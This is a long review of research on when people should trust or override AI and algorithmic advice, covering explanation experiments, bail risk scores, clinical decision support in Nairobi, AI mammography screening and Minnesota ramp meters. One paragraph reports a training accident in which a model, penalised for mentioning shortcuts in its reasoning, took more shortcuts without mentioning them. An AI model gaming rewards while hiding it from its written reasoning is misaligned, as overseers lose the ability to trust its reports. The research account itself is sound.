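In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that explanations did not help people judge whether an AI that disagreed with them was right in one kind of task, but did in another. In the first experiment, 27 students chose the missing picture in a pattern, saw an AI's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI. Cohen and colleagues analysed 206 cases in which the student's own answer had differed from the AI's. When the AI was right, students had the correct answer 65% of the time after seeing its answer and 62% after seeing the explanation. When the AI was wrong, the figure was 34% both times. The students' average confidence still rose from 3.6 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. The written explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model that solved only 10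 of the 16 puzzles.

Two larger experiments gave different groups of students different kinds of help. There were 20 students in each group, each answered ten hard questions, and the AI was right on six of them. Catching an error meant rejecting the AI's wrong answer and choosing the correct one:

| | Accepted right answers | Caught errors | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, AI explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
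| Visual puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic questions, AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic questions, AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic questions, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the visual puzzles, students who saw the AI's probability for each option caught an error in 30 of 80 chances, compared with 13 of 80 for students who read a fluent explanation. But the numbers are small, and the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .055). The two groups also saw answers from different AI models, so one model's errors may have been easier to spot. Cohen and colleagues first wrote that explanations substantially suppressed people's ability to recover from errors, but they withdrew that stronger claim in a revision.

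On the logic questions, students who read the AI's explanation accepted more of its right answers and caught more of its errors than students who saw only the answer, as they should if the explanation is good. This fits Fok and Weld's theory, because a reader can check an argument against the passage in front of her more easily than she can check a sentence about shapes against a grid of pictures. The probabilities helped little on the logic questions, perhaps partly because the AI often gave very high ones to wrong answers.

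Bansal and colleagues had used the same kind of logic questions and found no benefit from explanations. Their explanations were at most two sentences long, and the comparison group saw a display of confidence rather than the answer alone. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, explanations written by LSAT experts raised accuracy only to 55.5%, so the quality or style of the argument seems to matter as well as the task. Each group had 20 students, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

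Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate the answers to the visual puzzles would have been under a simple rule. They used the AI's answer if its probability was far enough above that of the AI's second choice, and otherwise kept the student's. This would have given 69.5% accuracy, compared with 60% for the AI alone. They devised the rule after the experiment and applied it to answers they had already collected, so it still needs to be tested on new people.

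### When the parts of a system agree

When a system combines several kinds of input, users might judge its advice better if they could see what each kind suggested. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested this with 240 people who judged whether used cars were overpriced. An AI assessed each car from its photographs, from its specifications, and from both together. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the two separate assessments. Half of each group also received written explanations. Three car experts supplied the right answers, and the combined advice was right for 75% of the cars.

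When the two assessments agreed, people who saw them accepted 80.0% of the right advice, compared with 70.8% for people who did not. But they caught only 25.0% of the errors, compared with 37.5%. Their accuracy rose by 3.8 percentage points because the AI was usually right, even though they were slightly worse at telling good advice from bad. With the same changes in behaviour, accuracy would have fallen if the AI had been right about fewer than roughly 58% of the cars.

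When the assessments conflicted, seeing them made almost no difference. This may have been reasonable, because Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the combined advice was right equally often whether the assessments agreed or conflicted. In a real system, conflict might predict errors, and people who received feedback might learn to use it. Agreement would probably still be weaker evidence than it looked, because both assessments came from the same model. A second opinion from a chatbot that shares training with the first has a similar weakness.

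The written explanations did a little better. They raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, while the share of errors that people caught went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. People therefore made more correct decisions overall, but showed no clear sign of getting better at spotting bad advice. Even the group that saw both the separate assessments and the explanations was right only 66.9% of the time, while accepting all the AI's advice would have been right 75% of the time.

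Mishra and colleagues suggest that the displays described how the AI had reached its advice but added no evidence about the car. They cite an earlier experiment in which even explanations with no useful content increased trust. They also cite a study of clinicians who accepted an AI's individual findings from an image more readily than its overall conclusion, because they preferred evidence they could weigh themselves.

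### Making people think before they accept

Another approach is to change how people decide. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) separates designs that explain the system from designs that encourage users to consider the evidence for themselves. For example, a system might make a doctor wait before it shows its diagnosis, or give her the evidence for and against several diagnoses without recommending one.

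Researchers call delays and similar obstacles cognitive forcing. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which such designs led people to accept less wrong advice but also less right advice. People also performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose its display by customer satisfaction might choose a less effective one.

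Asking users for their own answer first stops the machine's answer from shaping theirs and creates a record of every disagreement. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, used this design with laypeople who answered science questions and with doctors who diagnosed patients from written symptoms. Each participant answered, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, answered again, and then learned which answers were right. Participants rated their trust in the AI after each of 30 questions.

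When doctors disagreed with the AI, they switched to a wrong AI diagnosis 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Stated trust and reliance were more closely linked here than in the studies of doctors' general attitudes. Srinivasan and Thomason asked participants about one particular system, just after they had seen how it performed and immediately before their next decision.

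The researchers then had the assistant give reasons for its answer when the user's trust was low, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was high. Across the tasks, this reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. Forced pauses reduced over-reliance but did not help people who trusted the AI too little.

These results are promising, but only 20 doctors took part in each condition. The method also depends on people reporting their trust honestly and often, because Srinivasan and Thomason could not infer it accurately from behaviour. Since everyone answered before seeing the advice, the experiment cannot show whether answering first itself helps.

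### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the process that led to the choice. Many explanations are approximations that another program produces after the choice. Even when a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the text may leave out something that influenced the answer.

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally penalised a model when its written reasoning mentioned taking shortcuts, meaning ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone judging the model by its written reasoning would have thought it had improved, even though that reasoning had become a less reliable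 guide to its behaviour.

Google gave this as a reason for not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. The figures come from a single accident in one company's training, so they don't show how often other models leave out what drove a choice. But some shortcuts went unmentioned even before the penalty had its effect, and users normally can't tell whether a developer has trained a model's explanations to look acceptable.

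Fok and Weld argue that when someone has a single decision to make, an explanation that helps them check the answer matters more than one that faithfully describes how the model reached it. People often reach an answer quickly and justify it later, and the justification can still be sound. If a model's argument lets a student confirm the answer to a logic question, it doesn't matter whether the model found the answer that way, just as a computer can check a proof without a record of how anyone thought of it. The weights of a large formula are a faithful explanation, but nobody can use them to check an answer.

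This is right when the only question is whether an answer is correct. It doesn't cover a driver who suspects that the app is sending her the slow way to relieve the main road. Suppose the app gives a broken-down lorry as the reason, and she hears on the radio that there is one. The app might have diverted her even without the lorry. To learn what the app is optimising for, she needs a faithful explanation or, better, measurements of where it sends people when there is no lorry. Faithfulness also matters to the driver who knows about the market, because a list of inputs helps her only if it is complete.

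### Finding faults and contesting decisions

Defenders reply that explanations have other uses, and Fok and Weld agree. Developers have used them to find spurious patterns a model had learned. If a program diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a radiologist has good reason to doubt the diagnosis, even if the highlighting is only approximate. Developers can then remove the mark from the image and see whether the diagnosis changes. This test doesn't depend on the explanation being faithful.

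An explanation can help reveal a program's mistakes but offer little reassurance when it looks sound. Suppose the radiologist and a program disagree, and the program is right in 69% of such cases. Its explanation has an obvious flaw in 20% of the cases where it is wrong and 2% of those where it is right. If she sees a flaw, the chance that the program is right falls to about 18%. If she sees none, it rises only to about 73%. She should therefore take a bad explanation seriously but give little weight to a good one. Participants in many of these experiments instead became more willing to accept advice simply because it came with an explanation.

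People who are subject to a decision also have a claim to know the reasons for it. Fok and Weld mention the "right to explanation" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which concerns automated decisions that may significantly affect someone, for example legally or financially. A philosopher who thinks reliability is enough to justify believing a system's output could still accept this right, because its purpose is to let people object.

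People who are refused a loan are often well placed to use an explanation. If the bank tells an applicant it counted her income as £12,000, she can check that figure better than anyone. People can also object to a reason even when the figures are correct. For example, if a program labels a man a criminal based on his facial measurements, he can object to being judged by his face.

An explanation that omits the system's real reasons could waste this opportunity. If the bank's system refused the applicant mainly because of her postcode but the letter mentions only her income, she will correct the income and not challenge the use of her postcode. A lender that trained its system to avoid giving embarrassing reasons might produce such letters unintentionally, as Google's accident suggests. The applicant would be better protected if the bank also had to rerun the decision with her corrections,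 because a second refusal would show that income was not the only obstacle.

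## Trials and records from courts and clinics

Unlike most laboratory experimenters, researchers who study courts or clinics have to work out the right answer from what happened afterwards, and sometimes the decision itself keeps them from learning that answer.

### Bail judges who override an algorithm

Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 of these decisions, made by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges had the narrow legal task of releasing most defendants while limiting misconduct, which meant a missed court date or a new arrest.

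An algorithm scored each defendant's risk from facts such as age, earlier convictions and pending charges. It recommended detention for the 16% with the highest risk of a new arrest, and release for everyone else. Judges could override it for any reason. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining, overriding it in 18% of cases overall.

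These judges usually made up their minds before they saw the defendant, who then appeared by video for less than five minutes. They worked from a written report that contained the algorithm's scores and some details the algorithm did not use, such as the defendant's address, a description of the charge and any warning from a pretrial officer. The researchers could read these reports too, so they could see most of the information that the judges had beyond the algorithm's inputs.

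### Finding out what detained defendants would have done

Courts can see how defendants behave when judges release them against the algorithm's advice, but not how defendants detained against its advice would have behaved at home.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of those 80 commit misconduct, a misconduct rate of 15%. To release the same number, the algorithm would have chosen the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores. The judge released 70 of them, and 9 of those 70 committed misconduct. She detained the other ten, so the algorithm's misconduct rate could be anything from 11%, if all ten would have behaved well, to 24%, if none would. In the city's real data, the range is too wide to be useful. Anywhere from 0% to 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, depending on what one assumes about the detained defendants.

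Angelova and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing judges. The court's rota assigned people arrested at about the same time to judges almost at random, so the judges received similar defendants on average. Suppose another judge releases all 80 of her low-scoring defendants and 10 of them commit misconduct. If the first judge had released all 80 of hers, about 10 would have done so too. The algorithm's misconduct rate would then be 12.5%, which is 2.5 points lower than the first judge's 15%.

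Because few judges release everyone, the researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate, drew a line through the points, and extended it to where a judge would release all defendants below a given score. Repeating this for a range of scores gave them the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate the judges had chosen.

Comparing a judge with the algorithm when it is set to release the same share of people as she does separates skill from leniency. A judge who wants to release more people than the algorithm recommends, but ranks their risk the same way, will have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm in this comparison, so the rates will differ only if the rankings do.

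On average, the misconduct rate among people the judges released was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did worse than they would have done by releasing the same number of people at random, though the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 97%.

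The method depends on extending the line correctly. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and considered the full range of possibilities for the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The share was 91% when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, which they did because judges might have had a different aim, such as preventing violence even if more defendants missed court dates.

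Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 14.7% of defendants would have committed misconduct if everyone had been released, compared with 15.9% of those whom the judges did release. They conclude that the city could have released every defendant before trial and had a lower misconduct rate. But the gap is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate, and the number of incidents would still have risen, from about 13 to about 15 per hundred defendants, because more people would have been free to commit them.

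### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others. The two groups did not differ clearly in experience, political affiliation or legal training, although former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, so the advantage was not just luck.

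Both groups of judges treated the facts the algorithm used in much the same way, but they differed in how they used the other details in the written report. The weaker judges were more likely than the better ones to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more likely to release people accused of violence against an adult, or people about whom a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, even though these facts did predict misconduct.

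The weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After they heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The better judges showed no clear change. Of the 28 judges who answered a survey, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and less to race.

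In Lange's terms, all these judges had novel evidence, but most made worse decisions by acting on it. A user who thinks of a fact the system lacks should therefore also ask whether that fact has predicted the outcome in the past. An out-of-state address seems relevant to whether someone will return to court, but in this city it was a weak predictor.

The researchers call this part of their evidence suggestive. The details they could code explain only a little of the difference between the judges' misconduct rates and the algorithm's, which is a reason for caution. The weaker judges' rate was 3.5 percentage points above the algorithm's, and a model of how they used the information in the report accounted for about 1 point of that. The model accounted for almost none of the 1.5 points by which the better judges' rate fell below the algorithm's.

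When releasing people, the better judges also set cash bail less often and more often required supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. If treatment kept people out of trouble, part of these judges' success may have come from requiring it rather than from better predictions about whom to release. An algorithm that only recommends release or detention could not have provided that benefit, however well it predicted.

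### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Evidence from Dane County, Wisconsin, is less favourable to the algorithm. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used risk score. The trial covered 1,891 cases and randomised whether the judge saw the score's recommendation. The judge could demand cash bail or accept a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying.

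Randomisation offers another way to deal with the missing outcomes. On average, the cases with the recommendation and those without it contain the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. Any of these people who don't get a signature bond get cash bail, which is a mistake. So if more people get signature bonds and behave well when the judge has the recommendation, she is making fewer of these mistakes. Researchers can therefore measure the difference in mistakes between the two groups, even though they can't count all the mistakes in either.

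The judge agreed with the recommendation in 76% of cases after seeing it and 70% without seeing it, but made about as many mistakes either way. Always following the recommendation would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge. In cases where the judge didn't see the recommendation, it was cash bail 36% of the time, and the judge imposed cash bail 25% of the time. The extra mistakes from always following the recommendation would mostly have been requiring cash bail from people who would have behaved well without it.

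This does not necessarily contradict the results from the mid-Atlantic city. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the score with its own cut-off for cash bail, so its harshness counted against it. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm's cut-off to match each judge's release rate, which removed any difference in harshness. A score can rank defendants by risk better than a judge does and still recommend cash bail for too many of them. Dane County could correct that by moving the cut-off. The results may also differ because the county had better judges or a worse algorithm.

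A court deciding whether to follow such a tool therefore needs to know how well the tool ranks people by risk and where its designers set the cut-off. Setting the cut-off is partly a moral choice, because it depends on how much needless detention is acceptable to prevent one more offence. A judge who overrides the tool only because she disagrees with that choice is not misjudging risk.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on risk scores in courts and concludes that they have had modest effects at most. Judges override them often, and the review found no sign of the over-reliance that many lawyers fear. In Virginia, for example, a sentencing tool's influence fell over time. Overrides are harder to assess in sentencing than in bail decisions, because judges may also use a sentence to punish or deter. A judge who sends a low-risk offender to prison may still accept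 the tool's risk estimate.

### Recommendations and blame

Judges may follow a recommendation for reasons largely unrelated to whether they believe it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied a policy change in Kentucky, where judges could already see whether an algorithm rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011 the state began recommending against cash bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The way the algorithm calculated risk did not change, so the recommendation added no new prediction.

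For these defendants, decisions without cash bail were about 50% more common than they would have been without the new policy. The recommendation caused only part of this increase, because the policy also required judges to consider the risk rating, which some had been ignoring. Albright estimates that judges were already using the rating in about 80% of cases and, after adjusting for the other 20%, attributes a rise of 30–40% to the recommendation in cases near the line between moderate and high risk.

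A simpler check supports the same conclusion. It looks at defendants who faced only minor charges and had no earlier convictions, missed court dates or other risk factors. Judges hardly need an algorithm to see that these defendants are low-risk, yet decisions without cash bail rose by about 15 percentage points in this group too.

Albright's explanation is that judges face less blame for mistakes when they follow a recommendation. People will blame a judge if she releases a defendant on her own initiative and he commits a crime, but if she followed the state's recommendation, some of the blame goes to whoever designed it. This explanation fits the results, but Albright inferred it from the pattern of decisions and did not measure blame directly. Judges may also have read the recommendation as a statement of what the state wanted, or accepted it to save time.

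Whichever explanation is right, a hospital could probably get doctors to follow a system more often just by making them explain each override in writing. The effect on patients would depend on whether the discouraged overrides were good ones. In Kentucky the recommendation pushed judges towards leniency, but a recommendation to detain could presumably protect them from blame too.

### Workers who caught faulty scores

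People can sometimes tell that a particular score is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate with the help of a score that estimates the risk to the child. Because of a technical fault, some staff saw miscalculated scores. The researchers later worked out the correct scores.

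The staff had changed their decisions in response to the tool, but they were less likely to follow it when the score on the screen was wrong, even in cases where an override needed a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the family and the call, which seems to have helped them notice when a score didn't fit.

The fault created a useful test because it made some scores wrong for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the case. The workers also had an easier task than the bail judges. A score based on a wrong input can conflict with the records in front of the worker, whereas a judge who overrides a correctly calculated score has to predict better than the algorithm. People may therefore be good at catching faulty scores even if they are poor at improving on correctly calculated ones. This is a reason to keep staff able to override scores, especially when they can point to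 something the system appears to have got wrong.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a language model to look for mistakes by its clinicians. The program, AI Consult, reads the notes as a clinician fills them in and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Red means a possible danger to the patient. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but can ignore its advice. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who train for about three years and treat almost every kind of patient.

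*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult, a decision-support program. Independent doctors who read the notes from some of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the program. That is about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14.

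OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports that the doctors rated 5,666 visits. OpenAI makes the model behind the program, and it helped to fund and write the study. The doctors saw only the clinicians' notes, and a program that reminds people to record symptoms will make their notes look better even if it doesn't change the treatment. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI Consult group and 4.3% of the others reported not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

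The alerts alone did not change what clinicians did. In the first month, clinicians who could see the alerts left red ones unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same as those who couldn't. Penda then coached clinicians individually, tracked their responses and praised those who used the program well. The figure fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed near 40% among the others.

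Clinicians with the program also began to trigger fewer red alerts in the first place. They triggered them in 45% of visits at the start of the study and 35% at the end. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that the clinicians were improving their own practice. The clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid an alert.

### Better notes, but no clear change for patients

A later, larger test of the effect on patients was a randomised trial with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics in 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned AI Consult to 52 of the officers. Randomising patients instead would have weakened the comparison, because an officer could use what they learned from an alert about one patient when treating the next.

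The trial's main measure was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if, for example, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care, or was harmed by a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI Consult group and 2.0% of the others.

Adjusting for differences between clinics and officers reversed the direction of this small gap. The adjustment matters because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the AI Consult group and only 401 in the other. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with AI Consult as without it, with a plausible range from 0.55 to 1.08. A value of 1 would mean no effect, so the trial is compatible with a moderate benefit, no benefit or slight harm. The estimate is equivalent to five fewer failures per thousand patients, with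 a range from 13 fewer to one more.

A panel of family doctors compared records from 2,000 visits and rated the clinicians' notes in the AI Consult group higher for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. The program issues a red alert when it classifies something the clinician has written or left out as a problem, so these cases are close to disagreements. The panel considered 91.8% of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

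The panel judged 71.6% of the clinicians' responses to be unjustified, but this figure doesn't measure how often an outright override was a mistake. Clinicians rejected only 232 of the 1,000 alerts outright, so at least 484 of the 716 unjustified responses came from clinicians who had followed at least part of the advice. The panel may often have thought that following only part of it was not enough.

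### Why approved advice may not change outcomes

Good notes and safe advice are process measures, which record whether a clinician worked in the recommended way. Treatment failure is an outcome measure, which records what happened to the patient. Better process should lead to better outcomes, but several things can prevent or hide the improvement.

Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician does. About 98% of patients in the trial had no treatment failure even without AI Consult. Correcting the diagnosis of someone with a mild infection is good practice, but it doesn't prevent a treatment failure if the patient would have recovered anyway. Some of the failures were probably beyond the clinic's control, such as those of patients who could not afford to take their medicine as prescribed.

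Partial compliance weakens the effect further. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 patients would fail treatment without the program, and good advice could prevent 5 of those failures if clinicians followed it completely. If they follow it completely a fifth of the time, and following only part of it achieves nothing, the program prevents one failure per 1,000 patients, or about five in a group of 4,700. Chance alone would usually produce a larger difference between two groups of that size.

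Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, so it was likely to miss a smaller benefit. They report that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in rarer events such as death and admission to hospital. Fourteen days is also too short to show the benefit of some kinds of care, since a patient with untreated high blood pressure may feel well for years.

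The clinics were also a hard place to show an improvement. Penda already audits its clinicians' work and gives them feedback, so the program had less to correct than it might elsewhere. The researchers did nothing extra to encourage clinicians to follow the alerts, although the earlier study had suggested that coaching was important.

The program may also have improved what clinicians wrote more than what they did. Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference in how often clinicians gave feverish patients the right antibiotics, prescribed unnecessary malaria drugs, or started treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure. But spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 it cost to run the model. So some treatment decisions changed, but perhaps not in ways that affected whether patients recovered within two weeks.

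In the review of red alerts, the panel's ratings suggest that an alert's advice will usually be appropriate when a clinician has no specific reason to doubt it. The ratings do not show that her own plan would have harmed the patient, since two different plans can both be acceptable. For example, a test recommended by an alert can be a sensible precaution even if the result is normal.

### Letting AI decide who reads a mammogram

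AI Consult checks decisions that a person has already made. In the Swedish MASAI trial of breast cancer screening, an AI program helped decide how many radiologists would read each scan before they read it. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* describes how the program scored each scan in the trial's AI group for cancer risk from 1 to 10. Scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest went to one. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine.

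In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without the program. Its main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which should be lower if screening misses fewer dangerous cancers. Doctors diagnose interval cancers after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

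Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 1.55 interval cancers per thousand women screened with AI and 1.76 without it (82 cases compared with 93), or 12% fewer with AI. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 41% of the time, so the trial doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

The trial was designed only to test whether screening with AI led to at most 20% more interval cancers. The plausible range ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so AI screening narrowly met that limit. Because it was about as good and radiologists had 44% less reading to do, a health service short of radiologists could reasonably adopt it.

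Screening with AI also caught a larger share of the cancers (80.5% compared with 73.8%) without sending more healthy women for further tests. These percentages and the number of interval cancers imply that screening with AI found about 338 cancers and standard screening about 262. AI screening therefore found about 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer were diagnosed afterwards. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have made the woman ill. The number of cancers found is therefore an incomplete guide to how many women benefit.

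The interval cancer rate is partly a substitute for what patients care about most. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* that it is a very good surrogate for deaths from breast cancer. It reflects patients' health more directly than a rating of a doctor's notes does, but researchers would have to follow the women for much longer to find out whether fewer of them die.

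The MASAI trial can justify a health service's trust in a screening method, but it offers little help to a radiologist who disagrees with the program about one scan. The trial compared two screening methods, and the results of the one that used the program depended on its scores, its marks and the radiologists' own judgment. If a radiologist sees a suspicious shape in a scan that the program scored 2, the trial's success is not a reason to ignore it, because radiologists' judgment was part of the method that succeeded.

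### Choosing between a record and a trial

A trial that compares work with and without a system helps a manager decide whether to install it, but it may not show users when to override it, because good and bad overrides can cancel out in the average effect. In Dane County, for example, the judge's mistakes did not become less common when the recommendation was available. The recommendation may have changed few decisions, or it may have improved about as many as it worsened.

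A record of overrides is more directly relevant to the user, but only if researchers can recover the missing outcomes. Bail courts are unusual because judges get comparable cases by rota and the law gives them a single measurable aim. Most hospitals don't assign patients to doctors at random. If the most experienced doctor sees the sickest patients, her overrides may be followed by worse results even when she is right.

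A hospital could combine the two methods by asking doctors for their own diagnosis before showing them the system's, hiding the system's answer in some randomly chosen cases, and following all the patients long enough to see how they did. It would then know whether seeing the advice helped when doctor and system disagreed. Researchers can also use data from a trial like this to assess a system that nobody has installed. Ben-Michael and colleagues used data from their bail trial to test how a large language model would have decided the cases, and found that it would have done worse than the judge.

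Even good data may not be enough to decide which individuals should be free to override an algorithm. Angelova and colleagues had about 600 decisions per judge and estimated that about a tenth of the judges improved on the algorithm. But their estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify that tenth reliably. A doctor who remembers a dozen occasions when she was right to ignore the computer has much weaker evidence about her own judgment.

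## Evidence from systems that share out roads, organs and school hours

A bail algorithm or a diagnostic program gives advice about one person at a time. Other systems divide something scarce among many people, so a better result for one can mean a worse result for another. The operator of such a system, like the operator of an app that diverts drivers, needs to show that the group does better with the system than without it, and to identify who does worse.

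### Turning off the ramp meters

A ramp meter is a traffic light on the slip road to a motorway. It lets cars on a few at a time, which makes merging easier and helps keep traffic below the level at which queues form. By 2000 Minnesota had about 430 ramp meters around Minneapolis and Saint Paul. Drivers could see the red light and the queue in front of them, but not the traffic jam the meters might have prevented, and some thought the meters wasted their time.

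In Streets.mn's *Metering Motoring* (2014), the transport researcher David Levinson recalls that Minnesota's engineers expected a shutdown of the state's ramp meters to be "catastrophic". They did not regard waits on the ramps as an important measure, although some drivers waited more than 20 minutes. The state's transport department commissioned university studies that would have left the meters running, but in May 2000 the legislature insisted on turning them off.

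The ramp meters stayed off from 16 October to 8 December. Cambridge Systematics' *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2001), the official report, compares five weeks with the meters on and five weeks with them off on four stretches of motorway. With the meters off, the motorways carried 14% less traffic at the busiest times. A typical nine-mile drive on them took 2.5 minutes (22%) longer.

CBS News' *What Are The Benefits Of Ramp Meters?* gives this 22% as the increase in travel times, but the figure covers only time on the motorway. Drivers no longer had to wait on the ramp, so for someone who used to wait the average 2.3 minutes, the whole trip took only about 12 seconds longer. Cambridge Systematics estimated that the meters saved 25,121 hours of ordinary travel time a year across the region, worth about $250,000. That was less than 1% of the meters' estimated total benefit of $40 million.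 The consultants considered the estimate cautious, partly because it left out delays on long trips that began outside the test areas.

Most of the benefit came from more predictable trips and fewer crashes. Motorway travel times were almost twice as unpredictable without the meters, and the consultants valued the unexpected delay that the meters prevented at $25 million a year. Rush-hour crashes rose from 261 with the meters on to 476 with them off. But the meters were off later in the autumn, when days are shorter and the weather is worse, and the pattern of earlier years suggested there would have been about 377 crashes anyway. If autumn 2000 was otherwise fairly normal, the shutdown increased crashes by about 26%, rather than the 82% in the raw figures.

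The drivers who complained were nearly right about average travel time, but they could not notice crashes that didn't happen. They may also have been right about their own waits. Most reported waiting five to six minutes, which is about twice the average for the whole rush-hour period but consistent with measurements for the busiest hour.

### Who paid for the smoother traffic

The ramp meters favoured people who drove a long way. Going by the average figures, a driver had to travel a little over eight miles on the motorway to make up for a 2.3-minute wait, and 18 miles to make up for a five-minute one. Levinson and Zhang (2006), in *Ramp Meters on Trial*, found that the meters helped long trips more than short ones, and might not shorten trips at all once the wait on the ramp was included. An earlier version of the paper reports that on one road, Route 169, trips of more than three exits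 gained from the meters and shorter trips lost.

Only 54% of rush-hour travellers in the test areas regularly met a working ramp meter. The others included people who joined the motorway before it reached the metered area and benefited, without waiting, from the faster traffic that other drivers' waiting made possible. The final report of Cambridge Systematics' *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* lists unfairness to people who live near city centres among the possible drawbacks of ramp meters. Those residents are in much the same position as a neighbourhood whose drivers a navigation app diverts every morning.

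The shutdown let drivers compare trips with and without the meters. Support for running the meters as before fell from about 20% to 10%, while support for a permanent shutdown stayed at about 20%. About 70% wanted the state to keep the meters but change how they worked, most commonly by shortening the waits.

Minnesota left some ramp meters off, ran the rest for only four hours a day and let cars through faster. The US Department of Transportation's *Mn/DOT Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2002) reports that motorway traffic in autumn 2001 was 5–10% slower than under the old system. Even so, the share of commuters who wanted to scrap the meters fell from 21% to about 14%, according to another summary from the department.

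Minnesota later limited waits to four minutes, and the Star Tribune's *Early adopter* reports that the limit still applied when the system was 50 years old. Michalopoulos, Xin and Hourdos (2005) simulated the redesigned system in *Evaluation and Improvement of the Stratified Ramp Metering Algorithm Through Microscopic Simulation*. They found that it greatly reduced queues on the ramps, but that total travel time could be better or worse than with no meters, depending on the traffic. The state had accepted slower motorways in return for limiting each driver's wait. The shutdown gave it a good idea of how much slower they would be, but could not show whether the limit was worth it.

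### Google's rerouted drivers

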